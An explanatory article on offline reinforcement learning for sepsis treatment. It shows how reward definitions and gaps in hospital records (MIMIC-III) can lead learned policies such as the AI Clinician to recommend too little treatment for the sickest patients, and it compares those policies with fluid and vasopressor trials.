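# Reward definitions in offline clinical reinforcement learning and the under-treatment of the sickest patients

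## How a program learns treatment rules from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score of how they turned out. Much of its success has come in games and simulated robotics, where a program can fail and try again as often as its designers like. Because a program cannot experiment on patients this way, medicine relies mostly on offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns a treatment rule solely from the records of patients whom clinicians have already treated. The score, or reward, usually records whether the patient lived or died. Clinicians rarely give the most severely ill patients little or no treatment, but some of these programs have recommended it, partly because of how the reward was defined.

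### Sepsis and its treatment

Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), call it the third leading cause of death worldwide and the main cause of death in hospitals. Antibiotics attack the infection, but the patient's blood pressure may fall so low that too little oxygen reaches the tissues. Intensive care clinicians raise blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, which narrow them.

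Too much fluid or too high a dose of vasopressors can do harm, and nobody is sure of the right doses. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a later reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) listed the questions that decades of research had left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors, when to start them, and how to balance the two. This uncertainty is the main argument for using reinforcement learning for these decisions. A program that learned to copy clinicians would also copy their mistakes, whereas one that learns from outcomes could in principle identify the better of the treatments they gave.

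Studies throughout this literature measure severity with the SOFA score and blood lactate. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The current definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. Researchers working from records infer that clinicians suspected an infection if they prescribed an antibiotic and sent a sample to be cultured within a set time of each other.

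Some patients with sepsis do not have low blood pressure and so do not need a vasopressor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) examined records in which clinicians seldom gave one except to patients with very high SOFA scores. "No vasopressor" is therefore a very common entry in the data, and a sensible one for most patients.

### From a hospital stay to a series of decisions

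The usual source of records is MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an anonymised database of 61,532 intensive care admissions to one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers divide each admission into steps that a program can learn from, usually four hours long. If the data run from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, each patient contributes at most 18 steps.

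For each step, the program receives a state, which is a summary of the patient's condition. In the best-known studies, this is a list of about 48 numbers covering age and other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, the SOFA score, urine output, and whether a ventilator is in use. If a step's time window contains several heart rate readings, the researchers average them; they add up urine output. If a reading is missing, they may carry the last value forward for a limited time and fill any remaining gap using similar records, so the state contains estimates as well as measurements.

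The program also receives an action, the treatment that clinicians gave during the step. Researchers reduce it to two quantities, the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. They then sort each quantity into five levels. Level 0 means none was given, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the doses that were given. Combining the five levels of fluid with the five of vasopressor gives 25 possible actions. These don't include antibiotics, ventilation or any other treatment.

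Quartiles follow local habit, and some researchers prefer fixed boundaries that make clinical sense by themselves. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used such boundaries, and for fluids the two schemes differ a good deal:

| Level | Vasopressor, µg/kg/min (quartiles, Komorowski and colleagues) | Fluid in 4 hours (quartiles, Komorowski and colleagues) | Fluid in 4 hours (fixed, Sun and Tang) |
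|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | up to 0.08 | up to 50 mL | under 500 mL |
| 2 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 mL | 500–1,000 mL |
| 3 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 mL | 1,000–2,000 mL |
| 4 | over 0.45 | over 530 mL | 2,000 mL or more |

The quartile scheme puts 600 mL and three litres of fluid in the same highest dose category, so a program trained on it can recommend "the most fluid" without distinguishing a modest top-up from a full resuscitation.

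A similar complaint applies to the four-hour step. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within one window, and the average will hide both. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is "quite coarse" but defended it as a first compromise between how often hospitals record data and how fast patients change. Most later work kept it, and only two of the thirteen sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list avoided four-hour steps entirely. Any resulting harm may be hard to detect from the records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce policies that adapt poorly to any other timing. It also found that the usual retrospective checks miss this fault when they use data divided into the same fixed steps.

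### One patient, three decisions

This example uses an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia, and only three of the 48 numbers in her state. Her dose levels follow the quartile scheme.

| Step | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA | Treatment given | Levels (fluid, vasopressor) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4.1 | 8 | 900 mL, no vasopressor | (4, 0) | 0 |
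| 2 | 61 | 3.6 | 9 | 300 mL, norepinephrine 0.15 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 2.2 | 7 | 100 mL, norepinephrine 0.05 | (2, 1) | +100 |

She survives, so the last step earns +100; it would have earned −100 if she had died. This is a terminal reward, given only at the end of the stay. A designer can also add intermediate rewards, such as a few points at step 3 because her SOFA score fell from 9 to 7. The mathematics doesn't determine which to use. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues hold in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that the choice needs clinicians' input. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) still lists reward definition among the open problems.

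The program does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the stay, with later ones counting for slightly less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the woman's return is 100 at step 3, 99 at step 2 and 98.01 at step 1. If she had survived a stay of the full eighteen steps, her return at step 1 would have been about 84. Discounting also shrinks penalties, so a late death lowers the return at step 1 somewhat less than an early one does.

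A policy is a rule that gives the treatment, or the probability of each treatment, for every state. The pattern of treatment in the records is the clinicians' policy, which the technical literature calls the "behaviour policy". The program compares treatments by their action values, or Q-values. A Q-value is the expected return after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on.

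Rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death make action values easy to interpret. If a fraction $p$ of patients survive, the average return, ignoring the discount, is $100p - 100(1-p)$, or $200p - 100$. If ten patients in the woman's first state received treatment (4, 0), the action value would be about +80 if nine survived and 0 if five did.

An average like this describes the clinicians' policy only. After the first dose, those ten patients went on to receive whatever their clinicians chose. The program is looking for the best policy, which probably no patient in the records followed from beginning to end, so it has to calculate the values instead of averaging them. The calculation rests on the Bellman optimality equation:

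$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\big|\; s, a \,\big]$$

On the left, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action value of treatment $a$ in state $s$ if every later decision is the best possible one. On the right, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the patient's state at the next step, and $a'$ is any treatment available there. The expression $\max_{a'}$ picks out the highest of the 25 action values in that next state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything that might happen next, since two patients in the same state who get the same dose may respond differently, and the bar means "given that the patient was in $s$ and received $a$". In words, a treatment's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next treatment. At the last step, the value is just the reward.

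Through the equation, a single number at the end of a stay affects the value of every earlier decision. Survival after step 3 raises the value of the state at step 3, which raises the value of the treatment at step 2 that led there, and so on back to the first step. Once the program has these values, it chooses the treatment with the highest value in each state, and this rule is its policy.

### Learning without trying anything out

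Q-learning is the standard way of finding these values from experience. It starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each record moves the guess. Suppose the program's current guess is 40 for treatment (4, 0) in the woman's first state, and 70 for the best-rated treatment in her second state. The reward at step 1 is 0, so the record gives a value of 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 for treatment (4, 0). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guess moves a tenth of the way from 40 to 69.3, which brings it to 42.93.

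The best-rated treatment in her second state may differ from the one she received. If no patient in that state ever received it, the 70 is still roughly the arbitrary guess the program started with.

A program learning a game soon corrects an overrated move by playing it, losing, and lowering its value. The mathematical guarantee behind Q-learning depends on such repetition. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain that the simple version, which keeps a table of values, converges on the right ones if the program visits every combination of state and treatment infinitely often. Finite records can only approximate this by showing each combination many times. But records contain only what clinicians thought worth doing, and trying an unproven dose on a patient with sepsis to see what happens would be unethical, so the program cannot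 correct a value that is wrong because data are missing.

Komorowski and colleagues trained their model on 13,666 admissions. By their 2019 figures, a stay averaged a little over 14 steps, which makes nearly 200,000 recorded decisions. The model had 750 states and 25 treatments, or 18,750 combinations, for an average of about ten records each. Clinicians do not spread their choices evenly, so some combinations have fewer.

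### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, is the reference point for most later reinforcement learning work on sepsis. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and used 80% of them for training. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and used a clustering algorithm to sort the windows into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is one state, so any two patients in it get the same recommendation. Two further states stand for death and discharge. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with no intermediate rewards, and the discount factor was 0.99.

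Komorowski and colleagues deliberately chose to reward survival rather than blood pressure or urine output. Their 2019 reply cites trials in which treatments that improved such short-term measures worsened long-term survival.

The AI Clinician does not use Q-learning to find its policy. Its designers counted how often each treatment led from each state to each other state and turned the counts into probabilities. If a dose appears 40 times in some state and 10 of those patients moved to a certain other state, the probability is one quarter. With this table in hand, a procedure called policy iteration starts from a random policy, works out what every state is worth under it, switches each state to its best treatment, and repeats until nothing changes. (The 2017 system of Raghu and colleagues skips the clusters: a neural network takes the 48 numbers directly and estimates the 25 action values.)

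The designers took two precautions that bear on under-treatment. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could not recommend something clinicians had almost never tried. This removed the rarest treatments but not all uncommon ones. In 237 of the 750 states, 5% or fewer of the patients had received the treatment the program recommended. The designers also excluded patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment as futile. These patients are typically very ill and on high doses of vasopressors until someone stops the drug, and from then on clinicians are no longer trying to maximise survival. The designers feared that such records would teach the program spurious actions. They had to guess which patients these were, and chose those whose vasopressors had been stopped by the end of data collection and who died within 24 hours of it.

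On average, the finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. Its designers tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how they would fare under another. They never tested it on patients, and in 2019 they described it as "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

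The field has not got much further. *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes*, a systematic review of 36 intensive care papers, found that all of them reported algorithms outperforming clinicians, but only on retrospective data and with a high risk of bias. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still identifies lack of readiness for practice as the main limitation and calls for prospective evaluation before any such model guides bedside treatment.

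## The finding: minimal treatment recommended for the sickest patients

An average over all patients, like the one the AI Clinician's designers reported, can hide how a policy treats the small group of sickest patients. Researchers found the under-treatment when they split their results by severity.

### The first two reports

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used records of 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 (13%) died. They sorted the four-hour steps into three bands by the patient's SOFA score at the time (under 5, 5 to 15, or over 15), so a patient who deteriorated could contribute steps to more than one band. Within each band, they counted how often clinicians had chosen each of the 25 dose combinations and how often the program would have chosen it.

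In the two lower severity bands, the program seldom recommended vasopressors, much like the clinicians. Above a severity score of 15, its choices differed from theirs. Raghu and colleagues note the difference without stating its direction, but they write in a caption that the program used vasopressors sparingly, and clinicians did not at this level of severity. Riachi and colleagues later wrote that the policy recommended less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis.

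Raghu and colleagues also compared mortality with the gap between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the patient got. In the middle band, mortality was lowest when the two doses matched and rose as the gap widened. In the lowest band, too few patients died for the comparison to be informative. For scores above 15, mortality was not lowest when the doses matched. The policy failed here even though the test is lenient: clinicians choose doses according to how sick a patient is, so a larger gap may only mark a sicker patient. Raghu and colleagues attributed both results mainly to scarce data, since few steps had scores above 15, and cautioned against relying on the policy for these patients.

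Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) described the problem more directly in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, with only a terminal reward for survival or death. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which, they wrote, "makes little sense from a clinical perspective". They offered this as a short illustration of why evaluation matters and gave no figures for how strong the tendency was.

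The paper explains that most patients with high SOFA scores receive aggressive treatment, and many of them die because they are so ill. The program therefore associates every aggressive treatment with poor results. It has no records of equally sick patients who went untreated, so it cannot learn that they would have done worse. As a result, it can rate a treatment that clinicians rarely or never tried above the ones with known bad outcomes.

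Both explanations involve missing data, but Raghu and colleagues blamed a shortage of very sick patients, whereas Gottesman and colleagues blamed a shortage of *untreated* patients among the very sick. Suppose a database holds 200 steps with SOFA scores above 15, and clinicians gave substantial treatment in every one. Collecting 2,000 steps with scores that high would greatly improve the program's estimate of what happens with treatment. But if clinicians treated all of those patients too, the database would still have no record of what happens without treatment.

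The two reports are not independent evidence, because both groups used MIMIC-III and averaged the data over four-hour steps, and Komorowski and Celi co-wrote both papers. Their agreement therefore shows little about whether the same thing would happen with another hospital's records. The reports are more useful for comparing rewards, because Raghu and colleagues added intermediate rewards for changes in SOFA score and lactate, while Gottesman and colleagues used only a terminal reward.

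Riachi and colleagues overlook this difference. They attribute to Gottesman and colleagues the explanation that aggressive treatment earned low rewards because the reward function penalised the high SOFA scores of the patients who received it. That could have happened in the system Raghu and colleagues built, which penalised high and rising scores, but not with the reward in the 2018 paper, which did not depend on SOFA scores. A designer who removed the SOFA penalties and rewarded only survival could therefore still see minimal treatment recommended, as Gottesman and colleagues did.

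### Less intensive, rarely observed, harmful

Discussions of this finding often merge three claims about a recommendation: that it is less intensive than the treatment clinicians give, that clinicians rarely chose it for patients in the same state, and that it would harm the patient. Any one of these can be true without the others, as the first three invented patients below show. Each example assumes 100 records of patients in the same state as the invented patient.

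| Patient | What clinicians did in 100 similar cases | What the program recommends | Less intensive? | Rarely observed? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recovering, blood pressure steady on a trace of norepinephrine | 60 continued the drug, 40 stopped it | Stop it | Yes | No | No |
| B: moderate shock, two litres of fluid already given | 97 gave norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min, 3 gave 0.30 | 0.30 | No | Yes | No |
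| C: low blood pressure, fluid beginning to collect in the lungs | 70 gave another litre, 30 gave none | Another litre | No | No | Yes |
| D: severe shock, blood pressure collapsing | 100 gave a high-dose vasopressor | No vasopressor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Patient A's recommendation departs from the most common practice, but 40 records show how patients fare after it. Patient B's recommendation is for stronger treatment than usual and is safe, though three records are far too few to show that. For patient C, the program agrees with most clinicians and is still wrong. Only patient D's recommendation is the kind of under-treatment that critics worry about.

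The last column is easy to fill in for invented patients, but the records can't supply the answer for real patients like patient D, because no clinician left such a patient untreated. Gottesman and colleagues could see from the data that the recommended treatment was less intensive than usual and rarely or never tried, but they relied on medical knowledge to judge it a bad recommendation. They are very probably right about a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Their judgment needs more support for milder cases, since clinicians' usual doses may themselves be too high.

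### The case for less treatment

The evidence for those usual doses is limited. International guidelines recommend at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026, *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*). This recommendation is officially weak, and the guidelines make no specific recommendation on when to start a vasopressor. Several large randomised trials have since compared lighter with heavier treatment.

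*Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022) reported the CLASSIC trial, which restricted fluid in intensive care. Peake and colleagues ran ARISE FLUIDS, which intervened earlier in patients' care, in the emergency department, and combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors. The 65 trial enrolled patients aged 65 or over who were on vasopressors, most of them with sepsis, and allowed their blood pressure to stay lower than usual.

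| Trial | Patients analysed | Lighter treatment | Comparison | Deaths by 90 days, lighter v comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,545 | Median 1,798 mL of fluid in intensive care | 3,811 mL | 42.3% v 42.1% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 963 | Median 1,140 mL of fluid in 24 hours; 86.5% received a vasopressor | 2,248 mL; 67.6% | 16.4% v 14.4% |
| 65 trial | 2,463 | Target mean blood pressure of 60–65 mmHg; vasopressors for a median of 33 hours | Usual care; 38 hours | 41.0% v 43.8% |

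In each trial, chance could explain the difference in deaths. The main outcome in ARISE FLUIDS was days alive and out of hospital in the first 90, and the median was 76 in both groups. A fourth trial, CLOVERS, enrolled 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure and also found no mortality benefit from restricting fluid for 24 hours.

Some results favour lighter treatment more clearly. In ARISE FLUIDS, 5.0% of the patients who received more fluid developed pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), against 0.6% of the others. These patients are real counterparts to patient C. However, clinicians knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how often they reported the condition. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, an analysis of CLOVERS, covered 196 patients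 whose kidneys were already failing. Of those on restricted fluid, 21.7% died before discharge home within 90 days, against 39.4% on liberal fluid. The difference is large, but the subgroup is small and the researchers analysed it after the trial had ended. If the result holds up, a program learning from records ought to find that less fluid is better for recognisable groups of patients like this one.

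Higher blood pressure targets have not improved outcomes either. *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock*, a meta-analysis, found that patients with sepsis were 12% more likely to die under higher targets than under lower ones (95% confidence interval 2% to 23%). *The challenge of sepsis in older adults in the Emergency Department* reports that a more recent trial, OPTPRESS, found no benefit from aiming for 80–85 mmHg and possible harm to older patients with chronic high blood pressure.

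A program that recommends a litre less fluid or a slightly lower dose of norepinephrine than clinicians gave may well be right. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, which resembles the strategy that ARISE FLUIDS tested and found about as good as the alternative.

### Why the trials do not support withholding vasopressors

None of this supports leaving a patient in severe shock without vasopressors, because the fluid trials mostly replaced one treatment with another. *Molecular Phenotyping of Patients with Sepsis and Kidney Injury* reports that clinicians in the restricted group of CLOVERS used vasopressors as the main treatment for low blood pressure and could still give "rescue fluids" to patients who were severely short of fluid. In ARISE FLUIDS, the group that got less fluid got more vasopressor, but over two thirds of the comparison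 group also received a vasopressor. For that reason, St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (2026) calls it more a trial of restricting fluids than of restricting vasopressors.

Patients in the restricted groups had already received fluid before they entered the trials. Patients could join CLASSIC only after at least a litre of fluid, and the review *Fluids in sepsis* reports that they had already received a median of about three litres. Clinicians could give more if too little blood was reaching the tissues. Patients in ARISE FLUIDS had received a median of 1.5 litres before the trial assigned them to a group.

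The blood pressure trials compared targets in patients on vasopressors. In the 65 trial, clinicians in the lower-target group gave the drugs for five hours less at the median, but still for more than a day. The pressures achieved in the two groups were also closer together than the targets suggest. *The surviving sepsis campaign*, a paper on research priorities, reports averages of 66.7 mmHg in the lower-target group and 72.6 in the usual-care group. It also notes that patients entered the trial only after receiving what their clinicians considered adequate fluid. An average of 66.7 mmHg is well above the pressure of an untreated patient in severe shock.

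The difference in severity is a further obstacle. The median SOFA score in ARISE FLUIDS was 4, on a slightly modified scale, while Raghu and colleagues saw the policies diverge in patients with scores above 15. Under the trial's rules, clinicians were to start fluids and vasopressors together if a patient's blood pressure became critically low, whichever group the patient was in. This ruled out the minimal treatment that some learned policies recommended.

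There is some direct evidence on prolonged low blood pressure, but it comes from comparing patients within a trial rather than from random assignment. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, a later analysis of OPTPRESS, found that patients whose pressure stayed lower for longer during the first day were more likely to die within 90 days. Patients who had received more norepinephrine and vasopressin (another vasopressor) over three days also tended to die more often. Taken at face value, these findings could suggest both that patients need more vasopressor and that they need less. Severity is the most likely explanation for both, since the sickest patients have the lowest pressures and need the most drug. A program trained on hospital records has the same difficulty separating the effects of treatment from those of severity.

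EVIS (Early Vasopressors in Sepsis), a British trial of how early to start vasopressors, has yet to report its main results. DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, which tracks changes to the trial's registration, lists it as still recruiting, with its target cut from 3,286 patients to about 1,000 and data collection for the main outcome due to finish in November 2026. No trial is likely to test leaving patients in severe shock without vasopressors, so the recommendation to do so will still have to be judged mainly on medical knowledge.

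### Programs that recommended more treatment

Training on these records does not always lead to under-treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes programs that tended to recommend heavier treatment instead. The researchers based their reward on the one Raghu and colleagues had used, with small intermediate rewards tied to the SOFA score and a final +15 for survival or −15 for death, but much else was different. The programs made a decision every hour instead of every four hours, and they chose among nine treatments instead of 25 so that the records would contain enough examples of each. Their state also included quantities missing from the records, such as the resistance of the blood vessels, which the researchers estimated with a mathematical model of the circulation.

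For patients who died, the programs consistently recommended vasopressors in the states close to death, and did so in a larger share of states as death approached. Clinicians had given vasopressors only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. The programs also rated "no treatment" as carrying a higher risk of death than the other options, even 48 hours before death.

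Nanayakkara and colleagues checked whether the result was an artifact of their method. It also appeared in patients the programs had not trained on. It persisted when the researchers changed how they sampled the records, used a different learning algorithm, or had the programs recommend a vasopressor only if a set share of separately trained networks agreed. By contrast, the programs recommended fluids for the patients who died about as often as clinicians gave them.

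A similar reward can therefore accompany opposite recommendations for very sick patients. The researchers changed the state, the treatments and the time step all at once, so their study can't show which change mattered. The difference may come from the records. If clinicians gave vasopressors to dying patients about 40% of the time, the program had many examples of how such patients fared without them. Gottesman and colleagues attributed their result to the absence of such examples.

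Those examples may mislead because families and clinicians often decide to stop aggressive treatment when a patient is dying, and Nanayakkara and colleagues had no record of these decisions. They cite this as a reason not to conclude that clinicians were giving too little treatment. The gap could also affect the program's recommendations. If clinicians stopped vasopressors because they expected a patient to die, the data would show no vasopressor followed by death, and the program could overestimate the drug's benefit. For a related reason, the AI Clinician's designers excluded patients whose treatment they suspected had been withdrawn in this way.

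The set of treatments a program can choose from can also lead it to recommend too much treatment. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that decided only when to intubate a patient, which means inserting a breathing tube so that a ventilator can take over. Having only one decision made the learning problem much easier, but the program recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. They found that it had learned to identify patients who needed more care of some kind, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When they trained a program that could also choose fluids and vasopressors, the overuse disappeared.

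## How a survival-or-death reward can make an untried treatment look best

Gottesman and colleagues attributed the recommendation of minimal treatment to the records, which contained many poor outcomes after aggressive treatment and no equally sick patients who went without it. This does not fully explain the recommendation, because a program with no information about a treatment could just as well rate it badly. The rating depends on the numbers the designer assigns to survival and death, and on how the learning algorithm handles missing records.

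### A single reward at the end of the stay

A terminal mortality reward is zero at every step of the stay except the last, step $T$:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = \begin{cases} R_{\text{survival}} & \text{if the patient survives} \\ R_{\text{death}} & \text{if the patient dies} \end{cases}$$

The designer has to choose the rewards for survival and death, and the date on which to check whether the patient is alive. Komorowski and colleagues used +100 for survival and −100 for death, while Sun and Tang used +100 and 0. Raghu and colleagues used +15 and −15, on top of their intermediate rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients*, Nanayakkara (2022) notes that some researchers give +1 for release and −1 for death, and others give only a penalty for death. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives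 for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still describes the terminal mortality reward as a widely used baseline.

Multiplying the survival and death rewards by the same positive factor should not change the recommendations, just as converting prices from pounds to pence does not change which shop is cheaper. The size of these rewards matters mainly when the designer adds others, because it then determines how much weight survival has relative to them. Adding the same number to both rewards can matter a great deal, as a worked example below shows.

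The reward also depends on when survival is checked. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021), Peine, Hallawa and colleagues trained a program called VentAI to choose ventilator settings. In their MIMIC-III data, 15.8% of patients died within 90 days but only 11.1% died in hospital, so at least 47 patients in every thousand would receive opposite rewards under the two definitions. Sun and Tang checked survival earlier, at discharge or at the end of a record that ran to at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis. Only 5.9% of their patients had died by then, compared with 21% within 90 days in the records that Gottesman and colleagues used. The shorter window probably accounts for most of the gap, although the two groups of patients were not identical.

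A short window ties the outcome more closely to the treatment, but it counts a patient who dies on the fourth day as a success. A 90-day window includes that death, along with deaths unrelated to the fluids and vasopressors given in the first three days.

There are good reasons to reward survival. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) considers a reward at the end of care more reasonable than short-term rewards that a designer makes up, because the outcomes that matter appear only at the end. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) warns that a program rewarded only for reducing pain could learn to favour drugs associated with less pain in intensive care but more deaths after discharge.

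### What the reward leaves out

A patient who goes home well earns +100, and so does a patient who leaves hospital permanently dependent on dialysis. Riachi and colleagues add that a binary reward cannot account for secondary aims, such as a shorter stay or a lower cost.

Omitting decisions to limit life support causes a more awkward problem. If a family and clinicians agree to stop aggressive treatment, the death that follows receives the same −100 as a death that everyone was trying to prevent. The Bellman equation carries this penalty back to earlier steps, so it also lowers the value of the vasopressors and fluids that clinicians gave while they still hoped to save the patient. The penalty would also count against withholding treatment if the record included the untreated steps before the death, but if the record ends before those steps, the penalty falls only on the earlier, intensive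 treatment.

The outcome also doesn't show which treatments mattered. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls mortality a challenging objective because it comes after a long series of decisions, any of which may have caused it. Gottesman and colleagues had one outcome for up to 20 decisions per patient, and they note that with such data one can often judge a set of decisions only as a whole.

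A survival-or-death reward can lead to what *medR* (2026), which proposes a different kind of reward, calls "superstitious learning." A robust patient may survive poor care, and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Either way, the outcome counts for or against whatever treatment the patient happened to receive. This luck averages out over enough similar patients, but not if the patients who received more treatment were sicker to begin with.

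The discount factor determines how much smaller the penalty is for a late death than for an early one. With a factor of 0.99, a death at step 2 lowers the return at step 1 by 99 points and a death at step 18 lowers it by 84. Riachi and colleagues rightly say that such a high factor penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones. But Gottesman and colleagues used 0.95, which makes the two penalties 95 and 42. Postponing a death from step 2 to step 18, or by 64 hours, then raises the return by 53 points, more than a quarter of the 200-point difference between survival and death. A designer who picks 0.95 is therefore assigning a value to that extra time, perhaps unintentionally, although some families would value it and others would not.

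Nanayakkara proposes an alternative that avoids this, with a reward of 1 if the patient leaves alive and 0 otherwise. The program replaces the fixed discount factor with an estimated probability of surviving the step, which depends on the patient's state and treatment. This makes the discount clinically meaningful, but someone still has to estimate the probability for treatments with few or no records.

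### The argument, premise by premise

The explanation that Gottesman and colleagues gave in a few sentences has five parts:

1. Clinicians treat the sickest patients intensively.
2. Many of these patients die, so intensive treatment has a low recorded return.
3. The records contain few or no equally sick patients who received milder treatment.
4. The program gives milder treatment a higher value than intensive treatment.
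5. The program therefore recommends milder treatment.

Clinicians treat most of the sickest patients intensively. The argument is much weaker where exceptions are common, as in the records of dying patients that Nanayakkara and colleagues studied in 2021, because the data then include milder treatment.

Many of the sickest patients die, but whether their recorded return is low depends on the comparison. Under a ±100 reward, a group with 60% mortality has an average return of −20 before discounting. That is lower than the average of +58 for all patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21% of whom died, but it may be higher than the same group's return would have been without treatment. Determining which treatment is better requires comparing treatments among equally sick patients, and the records do not contain such a comparison.

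The way researchers define a state partly determines how few records of milder treatment it contains, because a broad state can group very sick patients with healthier ones.

The program then automatically recommends the treatment with the highest value, unless its designers bar it from recommending treatments that clinicians rarely use.

The weak point is therefore the claim that the program assigns a higher value to milder treatment. It doesn't have to, given the records. It may do so because of the value it started with, because a few mildly treated patients survived by chance, or because it carries over results from healthier patients.

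### Where zero lies on the scale

In an invented example with a single decision, 100 patients are in the same state. Clinicians treat all of them intensively, and 60 die. The program keeps a table of values that all start at 0. Training on the records moves the value of intensive treatment to its average return. No record includes the untried treatment, so its value stays at 0.

| Reward for survival | Reward for death | Average return of intensive treatment | Value of untried treatment | Program prefers | Untried treatment wins if |
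|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | −20 | 0 | Untried | More than half of treated patients die |
| +100 | 0 | +40 | 0 | Intensive | Never |
| 0 | −100 | −60 | 0 | Untried | Any treated patient dies |

The patients, treatments and deaths are the same in every row, and the program knows nothing about the untried treatment in any of them. All that changes is what a value of 0 means. Each starting value $q_0$ amounts to a guess about survival:

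$$p_0 = \frac{q_0 - R_{\text{death}}}{R_{\text{survival}} - R_{\text{death}}}$$

Starting an untried treatment at a value of 0 amounts to assuming that 50% of patients survive under the ±100 reward, and that none do if survival scores +100 and death scores 0. If survival scores 0 and death scores −100, it amounts to assuming that all patients survive, so a designer who only penalises death unintentionally gives every untried treatment the best possible starting value.

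With a ±100 reward, treatment in a state where 10% of treated patients die has an expected value of +80, well above an untried alternative's value of 0. The untried treatment has the higher value only where more than half of treated patients die. A program using this reward could therefore make sensible recommendations for most patients and strange ones for the sickest, which is roughly what Gottesman and colleagues reported with their ±100 reward. Confirming this explanation would require the values their program learned for the sickest patients.

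With complete records, the choice of zero would not matter. If a fraction $p$ of patients survive under some policy, the average return without discounting is

$$R_{\text{death}} + p\,(R_{\text{survival}} - R_{\text{death}})$$

The expected reward rises with the probability of survival, $p$, whenever survival scores higher than death, so all three rewards rank policies by survival. If researchers did have records of 100 equally sick patients on the milder treatment, and only 10 had survived, that treatment would score −80, +10 and −90 under the three rewards, and intensive treatment would score higher under all three.

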